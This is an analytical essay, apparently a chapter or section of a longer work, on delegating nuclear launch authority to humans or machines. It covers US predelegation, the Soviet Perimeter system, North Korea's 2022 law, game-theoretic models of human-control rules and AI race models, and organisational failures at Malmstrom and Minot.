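Nobody outside the government knows whether any American commander has delegated launch authority today. It is also unclear whether Nixon changed Johnson's instructions, or exactly what Johnson's advisers meant by a limited response. Feaver and Geers say that the government reportedly planned in 1976 to revoke some or all of the delegated authority. But in 1998 the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported that some elements still existed, according to unnamed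 sources, and that the White House would not comment. When officials released Eisenhower's instructions in 2001, they held back part of the text, apparently because the Defense Department said it related to current war plans.

### Perimeter, step by step

The Soviet Union reached a similar answer later. By the early 1980s, American missiles were becoming accurate enough to hit its leaders' command bunkers, and some could be launched from nearby submarines. Soviet engineers responded with a system called Perimeter, which Western writers usually call "Dead Hand".

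*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how the system worked, and Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who helped develop it, gave a similar account to *Wired*. In peacetime the system lay mostly dormant. In a crisis, a senior official switched it on, and it monitored a network of seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected them, it checked whether any communication link to the General Staff still worked. If one did, and no further sign of attack appeared for some time, probably between fifteen minutes and an hour, the system treated the leadership as alive and shut down. If no link worked, it transferred launch authority to the duty crew in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.

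The crew then decides whether to retaliate. David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote a history of the system, says three officers would be on duty and could fire small command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. As these rockets fly across the country, they broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles, which launch without any further decision from the men at the missile sites.

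The evidence for Perimeter's command rockets is much stronger than the evidence for its sensors, logic and crew. Engineers tested the rockets in flight between 1979 and 1986, and the system entered service in January 1985. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, publicly confirmed that it was still operating. Information about the sensors, logic and crew comes mostly from retired insiders, whom an American defence contractor interviewed in the early 1990s. They disagreed about how automatic the system was. General Varfolomei Korobushin said that Russia had a system that would launch all its missiles automatically. Andrian Danilevich, an adviser to the General Staff, said that the military had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official who had worked on arms policy, said that the system had been running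 by the early 1980s but that someone had to activate it. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, said that he and his colleagues had designed a fully automatic version, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev had turned it down on Korobushin's advice.

Most later accounts of the Soviet system, including Yarynich's and Hoffman's, put a human crew at the last step, not a machine that could launch by itself, as in the legend. Stories of a rejected automatic design would explain why some people remembered one. If the later accounts are right, the Soviet leadership chose to delegate to three officers rather than to a computer, which suggests that it feared a machine launching without orders. It is harder to judge how much safety the officers would have added. They would have sat underground with dead telephones and a panel reporting nuclear explosions, and would have had little way to check whether the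 panel was right.

Yarynich argued that Perimeter made war less likely. Without it, a leader warned of an attack must decide within minutes whether to fire, because he may soon be dead and his missiles useless. A leader who has Perimeter can switch it on and wait. If the warning is false, nothing explodes and the system shuts down, but if it is true, the missiles will still fly after his death. In September 1983, for example, Soviet computers falsely reported an American missile launch, and Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was an error and did not report it up the chain.

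This is a good argument, and the secrecy around Perimeter somewhat supports it. The Soviet government never announced the system, and a threat cannot deter an enemy who hasn't heard of it, so its builders must have wanted either revenge or reassurance for their own leaders. But the claim comes largely from people who worked on Perimeter, and no public record shows a Soviet leader holding back because he had it. Waiting is also risky, because while the system is on, a nuclear accident at a Soviet base combined with a communications failure could give three frightened officers the power to start a war.

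### North Korea's law of 2022

North Korea made its policy of automatic retaliation public in a law its parliament adopted on 8 September 2022. The law gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the nuclear forces. Under the law, if an enemy attack endangers the command system over those forces, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately", according to a plan decided in advance.

The law doesn't say what "automatically" means. It could mean that a machine would launch the missiles, or that missile officers have standing orders to fire once they lose contact, which would be predelegation much as Eisenhower practised it. The motive is easier to understand, because South Korea has said since 2016 that it would answer a nuclear attack by striking the North's leadership, and American forces could probably cut Kim's communications within hours of the start of a war. Three years before the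 law, Narang mentioned rumours that North Korea had at one time relied on its mobile phone network to command its nuclear forces. He wrote that it would not be irrational for Kim to delegate very quickly in a crisis or to adopt a dead-hand strategy.

Kim also gains from publishing the threat even if he has made no arrangements to carry it out, because an enemy who believes that killing him will trigger a missile launch has less reason to try. The law is therefore good evidence that he fears decapitation, but only weak evidence of what his officers or computers would do.

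### Using the loss of control as a threat

Perimeter was built to retaliate against a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether a state could also use automation to get its way in a war it had started. A nuclear threat in such a war is hard to believe, because carrying it out against a nuclear-armed opponent would be close to suicide. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees him do it, because the other then knows he can't swerve. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer might gain the same advantage, since the computer would fire even if doing so was irrational.

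They tested this on people such a threat would target. In September 2023 they asked 800 British citizens to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Everyone first read a warning from Vladimir Putin that NATO should not use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, which did not mention nuclear weapons. Each person then read one of two versions of a threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used them. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, an artificial intelligence system would launch automatically when Russia's sensors detected the attack, and British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was switched on.

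Automating the threat raised people's average estimate of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by about 12 percentage points. They also thought accidental use was more likely, by about 13 points. Twenty percent strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line when the threat was automated, compared with 11 percent when it was ordinary.

A second study, of about 1,060 people in February 2024, used milder wording and dropped the statement that a computer would have the last word. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but its effect on their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. In October 2024 the researchers put both nuclear threats to 117 members of the British parliament. The politicians put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 percent in both cases, so automation did not make the threat more credible to them. Yet they were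 about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when nobody could reason with the machine, or may have thought retreat would be easier to explain to voters.

The results from the public support the steering-wheel theory more than those from politicians, who are closer to the people who would decide. The scenario also favored automation by stating as fact that the system existed and was running, which Russia would have to convince NATO of in a real crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, accept that this would be hard, because no government would show its enemies the source code and any government could bluff. They call the effects meaningful but modest, and they expect most leaders to avoid automating nuclear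 use.

The experiment measured how targets react, so it can't show that any leader wants such a system. It does identify a motive, though, that the always/never dilemma leaves out. Leaders ordinarily try to reduce the risk of unordered use, but in a game of chicken that risk frightens the other side, and a leader who removed it would give up his leverage. Delegating to human subordinates can frighten an adversary in the same way. Narang writes that if Pakistan's army handed battlefield weapons to its brigadiers early in a war with India, India might face ten red lines instead of one, and he thinks this danger may strengthen deterrence.

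### When different states hand over the ability

Narang says that every state has to give someone the ability to fire at some point, and "the question is when". In Arceneaux and Feaver's three types, this happens in peacetime (delegative control), early in a crisis (conditional control) or late in a crisis (assertive control). Narang's scheme is similar but adds a middle stage for states that might reveal or test a weapon halfway through a losing war to bring in a powerful ally.

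| State | When units can physically use the weapons | Classification by |
|---|---|---|
| United States in the Cold War, Britain, probably France | Peacetime | Narang |
| Russia | Early in a crisis | Arceneaux |
| Pakistan | Early in a crisis | Narang |
| North Korea | Early in a crisis | Arceneaux, Narang |
| India | Late at first, possibly earlier now | Narang |
| Israel in the 1970s, South Africa in the 1980s | Middle of a war, if at all | Narang |
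| China | Late in a crisis or war | Arceneaux, Narang |

Outside observers made these judgements, and a single label can hide differences within one arsenal. Arceneaux expects Russia to move warheads from twelve central depots to its bases early in a crisis and probably to remove the coded locks. This fits the shorter-range weapons best, since analysts generally believe Russia's long-range missiles already have their warheads attached and are ready to launch. Narang counts the United States among the states that delegate in peacetime even today, but that has been less true since American submarine crews began to need a code from outside the boat. India might keep tight control of its land-based missiles until late in a war, while its submarine crews could fire as soon as they left port.

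Arceneaux and Feaver attribute the differences mainly to external threat and to distrust between leaders and the military. A severe threat makes leaders more likely to delegate early. Pakistan, for example, faces a larger Indian army that could reach its missile units or cut their communications within days, so weapons that required a code from the capital might never be used. Distrust makes late delegation more likely, and Arceneaux says political leaders usually adopt assertive control because they don't want a powerful military involved in nuclear decisions.

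China is the clearest case of a state that accepted the risk of being unable to fire. In Narang's account, it was prepared to absorb a nuclear attack before joining its warheads to its missiles. He attributes this to the lack of any conventional threat to its existence, and possibly to relations between the Communist Party and the army. Both would have favored storing warheads separately, so the case can't show which mattered more. The case is also becoming dated as China moves away from separate storage and sends missile submarines to sea.

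Leaders may delegate launch authority in peacetime out of confidence or fear. Narang thinks the United States and Britain delegated because they trusted their crews and procedures. But a state might also delegate because it expects its communications to fail as soon as fighting starts, and he suspects that Pakistan came close to this during its 1999 war with India, a year after its first nuclear tests. Pakistan's leaders may have feared a launch without orders as much as Britain's did, but keeping launch authority to themselves put their ability to retaliate at greater risk.

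### Whether the risk outweighs the gain

The third step of the argument for a self-enforcing rule is that the added risk of unordered use outweighs what a state gains from delegation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader thinks delegation would assure a response and so cut the chance of a surprise attack over the next decade from 3 in 100 to 1 in 100, but would add a 1 in 200 chance of unordered use. If he considers the two disasters equally bad, he should delegate. If his arsenal is so secure that the risk of a surprise attack is only 1 in 1,000 to begin with, he should keep control, even though he fears unordered use no more than in the first case.

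The history fits this better than it fits the third step. Eisenhower worried enough about reckless use to edit the instructions himself, but he still issued them, and his two successors kept them in force. The Soviet Union also delegated, although its leaders had strong reason to fear independent generals. Both governments seriously feared decapitation, so their choices are the best test of the third step, and they contradict it. China's restraint is weaker evidence because China faced less pressure. A leader who wants to use the risk itself as a threat would have a further reason to delegate, even with little fear of a surprise attack.

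In every well-documented arrangement, leaders delegated the launch decision to people rather than machines, and the Soviet military seems to have drawn up a fully automatic system and rejected it. Fear that weapons will be used without orders may therefore be strong enough to keep a human somewhere in the launch process, even where it was too weak to keep the decision with the political leadership. But a rule that required only a human in the process would have permitted both LeMay's standing authority and Perimeter, which left the decision to three officers in a bunker.

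## When a human-control rule enforces itself, and when it does not

The argument that the rule enforces itself holds only if each state would keep humans in command whatever its rival does, but a state gains more from delegating once its rival has automated. A small model leaves out most of the complications of real crises, but it shows how much this added gain matters and which quantities the argument depends on.

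### Two states and one crisis

Before a crisis, two rival states must each choose whether to keep human authorisation or delegate the decision to a machine, and neither can see the other's choice. In the crisis, a state may fail to act when its leaders would have wanted it to, or its weapons may be used without an order.

Delegation makes failures to act rarer, which lowers a state's expected loss by g, and unordered use more common, which raises it by c. (Expected loss is the chance of a disaster multiplied by the damage it would do.) The reduction g is g1 against a rival that keeps humans in command and g2 against a rival that delegates. A faster opponent gives a human less time, so g2 is larger. The model keeps c the same in both cases, although two automated forces might set each other off, which would make delegation more dangerous against a rival that had also delegated.

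A state should delegate if the saving is larger than the added cost. Since it cannot see its rival's choice, it has to guess. If p is the probability that the rival keeps humans, the expected saving is p × g1 + (1 − p) × g2. Keeping humans is better when c exceeds this sum, which rearranges to:

p > (g2 − c) / (g2 − g1)

If c is above g2, the right-hand side is negative and any probability satisfies the condition. The state keeps humans in command even if it is certain that its rival has delegated, so a human-control rule enforces itself. The five-step argument holds only if c is above g2 for every state.

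If c lies between g1 and g2, the state keeps humans in command only if it thinks its rival probably does too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a trust dilemma. Each state would prefer that both keep humans in command, but would delegate if it expected the other to. It is stable for both to keep humans in command or for both to delegate, once each expects the other to do the same.

If c is below g1, the probability required by the formula is above 100%, so the state delegates no matter what it believes. If both states would have lost less had they both kept humans in command, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

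### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. A state loses 100 if it fails to act and 1,000 if unordered use occurs. If its rival keeps humans in command, the state fails to act 5% of the time if it also does so and 3% of the time if it delegates. Delegation therefore reduces its expected loss from failing to act by 2% of 100, so g1 is 2. If the rival delegates, the state fails to act 35% of the time with humans in command and 10% of the time if it delegates, so g2 is 25. The chance of unordered use with humans in command is 0.1%. The table shows one state's expected loss at three levels of machine reliability.

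| Chance of unordered use with delegation | Both keep humans | It delegates, rival keeps humans | It keeps humans, rival delegates | Both delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 6 | 34 | 36 | 41 |
| 1.1% | 6 | 14 | 36 | 21 |
| 0.2% | 6 | 5 | 36 | 12 |

At 3.1%, delegation adds 3% of 1,000, so c is 30, more than either saving. A state that knows its rival has delegated still prefers to keep humans in command, because it loses 36 with them and 41 without them.

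At 1.1%, c is 10, and the state keeps humans if p is above (25 − 10) / (25 − 2), or about 65%. Two states that trust each other this much lose 6 each, while two states without that trust lose 21 each, even though their weapons and their fear of unordered use are the same.

At 0.2%, c is only 1. Delegating cuts a state's loss from 6 to 5 if its rival keeps humans and from 36 to 12 if its rival delegates. Both states therefore delegate, and each loses 12 instead of the 6 it would lose if both kept humans.

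### Better machines weaken the restraint

If engineers make the machines about fifteen times less likely to fire without an order, moving from the top row to the bottom row, both states end up worse off. Fear of unordered use had kept them from adopting a technology that speeds up the crisis for everyone. In the bottom row each state loses 12, of which 10 comes from failing to act in time, so each would still lose 10 even if the machines never fired without an order.

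This result depends on the numbers. If delegation cut the chance of failing to act against a fast rival to 3% instead of 10%, two delegating states in the bottom row would lose 5 each, and better machines would be an improvement. Either way, the restraint weakens as the machines get better. In the example, a state needs to be only 22% sure of its rival when the chance of unordered use is 2.1%, but 87% sure when it is 0.6%. Below 0.3%, even complete trust is not enough.

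The history of arms control also suggests that a large g is hard to resist. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviewed attempts to restrict weapons since ancient times and concluded that a weapon's military value is the most important factor in whether states want to limit it. Pope Innocent II banned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1139, but crossbows were effective, and within decades armies across Europe were using them.

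Past restraint is therefore a poor guide to future restraint. If Soviet commanders did reject a fully automatic version of Perimeter, they were judging the computers of around 1980. Their refusal shows that c was large then. A later general with a much better computer could share all their fears and still accept a fully automatic system.

### What verification adds

When c is above g2, inspections do not make a state more willing to keep humans in command, so they would expose its command system for no benefit.

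When c lies between g1 and g2, even mediocre inspections can decide the outcome. Suppose a state in the 1.1% example thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival keeps humans in command, but needs that chance to be 65%. It sends inspectors who would catch only half of all cheats but would never accuse an honest state, and they find nothing wrong. Out of 100 such rivals, all 50 honest ones would pass, and so would 25 of the 50 cheats. The chance that a rival that passes is honest is therefore 50 in 75, or 67%, which is just enough. The rival needs similar reassurance, because it will delegate if it expects the first state to.

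When c is below g1, a state delegates even if it is certain that its rival keeps humans in command, so verifying this is not enough. Inspections help only if a state expects to suffer for cheating, for example because its rival will delegate in the next crisis. In the 0.2% example, a state gains 1 now by cheating and loses an extra 6 if it faces a delegating rival next time. If a similar crisis were sure to follow, a better than one-in-six chance of being caught would deter the state from cheating. But after a nuclear war, there may be no next crisis in which the rival can punish it.

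### The trust problem in a race to superintelligence

Most published models of this kind are about whether to build powerful AI, a different decision with a similar structure. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. Supporters of racing usually assume that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions and argue that they make racing irrational.

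If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, a rival might risk war to destroy the project before it was finished. A system that could defeat any army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and hurrying would make losing control more likely. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. A state that understood this would prefer that nobody built the system, and would race only if it thought its rival was racing.

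Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. In the game their text describes, a state that races alone should get 2 and a state that holds back alone should get 0. (Their printed table reverses these two, which would make holding back best whatever the rival did.) With the corrected payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. This threshold is low because mutual restraint is worth far more than any other outcome, and they conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

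They also give an example in which fear of losing control is not enough. An American government thinks there is a 10% chance that if it builds superintelligence, it will lose control of it and destroy humanity. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it doesn't, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction. A government that cares only about its own survival builds superintelligence, because although its fear of losing control is intense and well founded, it is more afraid of Chinese domination.

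Abraham, Kavner and Moon make the opposite diagnosis in the title of *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, although their model also includes what states earn from AI during the race and what they believe about its costs. Which label fits depends on how a state ranks the outcomes. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, presents limits on autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma by assuming that a defence minister would most like to build them while his rival holds back. A minister who worried more about his own drones misfiring could face an assurance game with the same rival and weapons.

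In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that choose between pausing work on superintelligence and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Each state's best choice depends on the cost of losing control, measured in multiples of the value of winning safely. For two evenly matched states with little uncertainty about the technology, where the winner takes everything, their formulas give boundaries of about 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9 each state pauses whatever the other does, below 1.6 each races whatever the other does, and in between each wants to do what the other does. These are the same three cases as in the human-control model, even though the decision is different and the states are competing for a prize.

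When one state is ahead, Roussel and colleagues find a fourth possibility, in which the leader pauses and the state behind it races. Human control has a similar problem, because a state with a vulnerable arsenal gains more from delegation than one with a secure arsenal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. If such a state delegates whatever happens, a rival in the 1.1% row of the table loses 36 if it keeps humans in command and 21 if it delegates. The rival will therefore delegate too, although it would have kept humans in command against a more secure opponent.

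Katzke and Futerman's reasons for optimism about verification are hard to apply to human control. They expect a superintelligence project to need huge new data centres that satellites can see, and they think inspectors could tell it apart from civilian work without learning many military secrets. Satellites can't see launch software, and inspectors couldn't check it without learning many military secrets. Scharre and Lamberth found that many successful agreements had no formal inspections, but in those cases states could usually see for themselves what others were doing. Verification would help most in the assurance game, but a human-control rule is unusually hard to verify.

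### When information makes things worse

Learning more about a rival can also be dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability, then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

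A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it puts on a rival's success depends on "enmity". At zero enmity it doesn't care who wins, and at full enmity a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. More enmity always makes disaster more likely. The danger falls as capability comes to matter more than risk-taking, because a team then gains less by cutting corners. Adding teams usually increases the danger.

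Surprisingly, more information can make disaster more likely. For two teams with full enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2, the formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The chance is 33% if each knows only its own, and about 42% if each knows both. A team that doesn't know where it stands has to choose its precautions for an average race, while a leading team that sees a rival close behind can be only as safe as its lead allows. At full enmity, a lead of 0.1 leads to a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

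When rivals are not very hostile, though, openness between them can be safer than each knowing only its own capability. With half as much enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1, the danger is about 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know everyone's. It is still at least as safe for teams to know no one's capability, including their own.

These results concern knowledge of what a rival can do, while verification is meant to show what it has chosen to do. Inspectors in a command post would find it difficult to learn one without the other. Suppose they confirm that an officer still authorises launches, but also learn that new missiles and software let him do it in ninety seconds. Their government now has less time than it thought, even against a rival that keeps humans in command. If this raises g1 from 2 to 12 while c is 10, the government will delegate, although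 the rival kept its promise.

The inspected state also has a reason to object to monitoring. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often reveals enough to threaten a state's security.

### Easy compliance may mean an easy rule

If states kept a human-control rule for twenty years without inspections or penalties, their compliance would not necessarily show that the rule enforced itself or that a stricter one would. In the 1990s a group of scholars drew that kind of conclusion from compliance with treaties in general. They found that states mostly complied and that enforcement had little to do with it, and they recommended treating violations as management problems.

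Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied with a story about school orchestras. A school board member who wants to cut music budgets counts mistakes at concerts in two districts and finds no more in the district that cut rehearsals by 75%. She concludes that rehearsals make no difference, but the orchestras that practised less may have switched to easier music. Governments similarly choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating promises they expect to break.

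To judge a compliance record, one has to know how far the treaty required states to depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues call this the depth of cooperation. They argue that deeper treaties usually create more temptation to cheat, so they need heavier punishment. In their example, two countries that would otherwise charge each other tariffs of 100% can sustain a 5% cut by threatening two rounds of retaliation, but even a threat to retaliate forever can't support a cut of more than about 37%.

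Downs and colleagues' reading of arms control fits this. The SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union let the number of land-based long-range missiles with multiple warheads grow by 40% between its signing and 1985. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and the parties broke it repeatedly. One Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit. Downs and colleagues admit that some later treaties made deep cuts without enforcement provisions, but they doubt the cuts were as deep as they looked, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have cut its forces anyway.

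In the human-control model, a rule has no depth when c is above g2. Every state complies perfectly because it would have kept humans in command anyway. Twenty years of compliance would then show that machines had been unreliable during that time, and would give no reason to expect continued compliance once machines improved.

An assurance game complicates the criticism, because a rule can achieve a lot without punishment if it changes what states expect of each other. The two states in the 1.1% example might both delegate without a rule but keep humans in command with one, which would cut each state's expected loss from 21 to 6. This rule is deep by Downs and colleagues' measure because it changes what both states do, yet neither state would want to break it while it trusted the other.

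### Losses that fall on others

The term c includes only the damage that unordered use would do to the state that delegates. Much of the damage could fall on the people its weapons hit, on neighbours under the fallout, or on the rest of the world. In the 0.2% example, delegation adds 1 to a state's own expected loss. If each unordered use also did 4,000 of damage to others, the total added expected loss would be 5, more than the 2 that delegation saves against a rival that keeps humans in command, but a government that counted only its own losses would still delegate.

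A state's incentive to keep humans in control depends on the weapon. An unordered nuclear strike on a nuclear-armed rival would probably bring retaliation, so the state that lost control would suffer heavily too. If a machine wrongly kills a few foreign civilians, its owner may only have to apologize. Self-interest is therefore a better safeguard against accidental nuclear war than against smaller, more frequent mistakes, even if their total harm is large.

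Roussel and colleagues assume that losing control of a superintelligence ruins everyone, including the state responsible. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. But even when the damage is shared, each state considers only the harm to itself and ignores the harm to its rival, so it takes more risk than the two would accept together.

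### Leaders can misjudge the odds

Leaders act on what they believe c to be. Suppose delegation carries a 3.1% chance of unordered use, but both governments believe the chance is 0.2%. Both delegate, each expecting to lose 12, when the actual expected loss is 41 each. If they had known the true chance, both would have kept humans in command without any agreement, and each would have lost 6. In this example, misjudging the machine does more harm than any amount of distrust between the states.

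Experience corrects such mistakes slowly because the disasters are rare. If delegation carried a 1.1% chance of unordered use in each crisis, a force would have about a 57% chance of getting through 50 crises without an incident. At 0.2%, the chance would be about 90%. A government could therefore learn little about which risk its system carried from a clean record over 50 crises, which is far more than any pair of nuclear states is likely to have had. Tests and simulations can produce many more trials, but they may miss whatever makes a real crisis unusual. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), no method exists for verifying whether an advanced AI model's military decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation. Governments lack such a method for judging their own systems, just as inspectors lack one for judging a rival's.

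A government could misjudge the danger in either direction, and one that overestimated it would keep humans in control longer than it needed to. But there are some reasons to expect governments to underestimate it. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a belief in AI's superhuman precision or reliability may make its uses seem less dangerous. Rendall and colleagues worry that apparent success in controlling AI will breed complacency, as they think decades without nuclear war have done. A machine that works well every day in peacetime gives its owners good evidence about routine conditions but very little about how it would perform in a crisis.

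Leaders can also misjudge g, the gain from delegating. AI is harder to count than missiles, and Rendall and colleagues expect rivals to reach different conclusions about how it affects the balance of power. A government that overestimates its rival's speed will overestimate g, and may automate in response to a threat that doesn't exist. The estimates usually come from the armed services and the contractors who build the systems, and both may have different priorities from political leaders.

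## Whether armed services act on the state's interest in control

In the model of two rival states, each state is one person who sees the danger of weapons being used without orders and acts on it. A real president sees very little of the arsenal. Officers write the launch procedures, airmen check the warheads and contractors write the software, and they may care more about finishing the day's work than about the risk of a war. Since the 1980s, political scientists have argued about how much this matters, mainly in a debate between Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan over whether the world would be safer if more countries had nuclear weapons.

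### Waltz's argument from incentives

Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that a slow spread of nuclear weapons might make the world safer, because the destruction they threaten deters states from starting wars. This requires that each state's weapons not be prone to accidental or unauthorised use. Waltz thought new nuclear states would take good care of their weapons because they have "every incentive to do so". A government whose warhead hit another country by accident would expect retaliation.

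He also argued that every nuclear state so far had kept control of its weapons, even in the early years, when the weapons were crude and relations between the United States, the Soviet Union and China were at their worst. A country able to build a bomb must have skilled scientists and engineers, who can also look after it. Very unstable governments rarely start nuclear programmes, which take many years to produce anything.

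Waltz preferred civilian control but didn't think safety depended on it. He wrote that generals dislike uncertainty and that nobody knows what a nuclear battlefield would look like, so soldiers may be more cautious than civilians. Even where soldiers run an arsenal, therefore, a critic of Waltz still has to show that they don't act as the state's interest requires.

### Sagan's reply from organisation theory

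In *More Will Be Worse*, his chapter of a later book he wrote with Waltz, Sagan accused Waltz of confusing what rational states should do with what real states will do. He drew on organisation theory, which studies how large bodies such as companies, hospitals and armies make decisions. People in large organisations can't think every problem through, so they follow routines and often accept the first option that seems good enough. They also tend to fix on a narrow target they can measure and lose sight of its purpose. Groups within an organisation want different things, and one group may get what it wants at the expense of the whole.

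These habits keep leaders from learning about failures. When something goes wrong, senior officers have a reason to blame the operator, because this clears them of responsibility and firing someone is easier than changing a procedure. Operators know this, so they avoid reporting mistakes. A president who badly wants to prevent unordered use may then never hear about the incidents he would need to study to know what to fix.

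Sagan also used the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways that nobody planned or easily understands, and where each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to intervene. A large nuclear force that must retaliate promptly has both features. Adding backup devices can make accidents more likely, because the devices create more interactions.

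The Joint Chiefs opposed locks, but Sagan's history suggests that officers do not simply care more about the always side of the dilemma. In the mid-1950s Strategic Air Command planned to send its bombers in a crisis to overseas bases that a Soviet surprise attack could easily have destroyed. SAC officers resisted criticism of the plan, and civilian analysts from RAND had to go over their heads to get it changed. The navy's leaders were reluctant to build missile submarines, which became the safest part of the arsenal, because they feared the submarines would take money from traditional ships. Both services wanted to be ready to fight, but they put their own budgets and customs ahead of weapons that would survive an attack.

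### October 1962

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan looked for failures of control in American nuclear forces. He considered the United States a hard test for his theory because it had a professional military under strong civilian control. Three incidents he describes happened during the Cuban missile crisis.

At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, SAC put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten test missiles at the start of the crisis. It then launched the tenth over the Pacific because the test was already scheduled. Nobody responsible had considered that Soviet intelligence might learn about the warheads and mistake the test for an attack.

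Officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana seriously breached the safety rules by rigging their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them immediately and without anyone else's help. When investigators examined the breach after the crisis, somebody altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out.

On 28 October, the North American air defence command received a report that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. No explosion followed. A radar operator had inserted a training tape that simulated an attack, and the officers in the control room had mistaken the simulation for a real attack.

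Malmstrom is the strongest evidence against Waltz. The officers gave themselves the ability to start a nuclear war in the same weeks that Kennedy was worrying about who could fire the missiles in Turkey. They were presumably trying to be ready, and Sagan doesn't say they intended to fire without an order. But the president's fear of unauthorized use didn't stop them, and the cover-up kept their superiors from learning what they had done. The other two incidents were mistakes and mainly show that routines continue during a crisis unless someone thinks to stop them. According to Sagan, the commands didn't change the relevant procedures after any of the three incidents and repeated many of the same risky operations during a nuclear alert in October 1973.

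SAC's flights over Thule in Greenland show how a safety measure can create a new danger. The United States had a radar station there to warn of Soviet missiles. If contact with the station failed, commanders needed to know whether the cause was a broken link or an attack, so they installed sensors that would detect a nuclear explosion. SAC wanted its own confirmation and kept a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons circling overhead. If the bomber had crashed onto the station and one of its weapons had exploded, the sensors would have indicated a nuclear attack on Thule. Civilians ended the routine flights of armed bombers in 1968 after a series of crashes, but SAC still planned to fly over Thule with nuclear weapons in future crises.

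### From Minot to Barksdale in 2007

In 2007 the US Air Force was flying old cruise missiles, with their nuclear warheads removed, from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. Each B-52 carried twelve, six under each wing. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) explains how six live warheads ended up on the flight of 30 August.

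Staff at Minot decided to replace one of the two sets with another whose parts were closer to expiry. They changed the movement plan but not the crews' worksheets, so the crews collected an unprepared set with the warheads still inside. A missile looks the same from the outside with or without a warhead, so four groups were supposed to check: the crew that opened the store, the crew that towed the missiles, the aircraft's crew chief and the aircrew. None of them checked that set properly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* reports that an officer on the aircrew inspected only the other set, which was harmless. The live weapons then sat at Barksdale for nine hours before a ground crew followed the procedure and found them.

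The checks had decayed gradually. Crews were supposed to spend about 45 minutes inspecting the store before any other work began, but to save time they had started hooking up the trailer during the inspection. Crews had once marked harmless missiles with several placards and a ring of orange cones. By 2007 the marking at Minot was a sheet of paper somewhere on the set. Some airmen didn't think an instruction to "verify" the contents meant they had to look. Nobody above the officers who ran the base had properly reviewed the shortcuts, and inspectors had missed them. The inspectors' exercises sometimes required a base to prepare only one aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking* reports that General Larry Welch, who led the Board's inquiry, told the Senate the inspections had become too limited to show whether units were ready.

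Senior officials had also received warnings for at least a decade that attention to nuclear weapons was declining. Minot therefore supports what Sagan says about routines and ignored warnings, but not the idea that officers care too much about being ready to fire. The airmen and their commanders had become more interested in conventional bombing. B-52 aircrews and weapons handlers typically told the Board that they spent 5% to 20% of their time on the nuclear mission.

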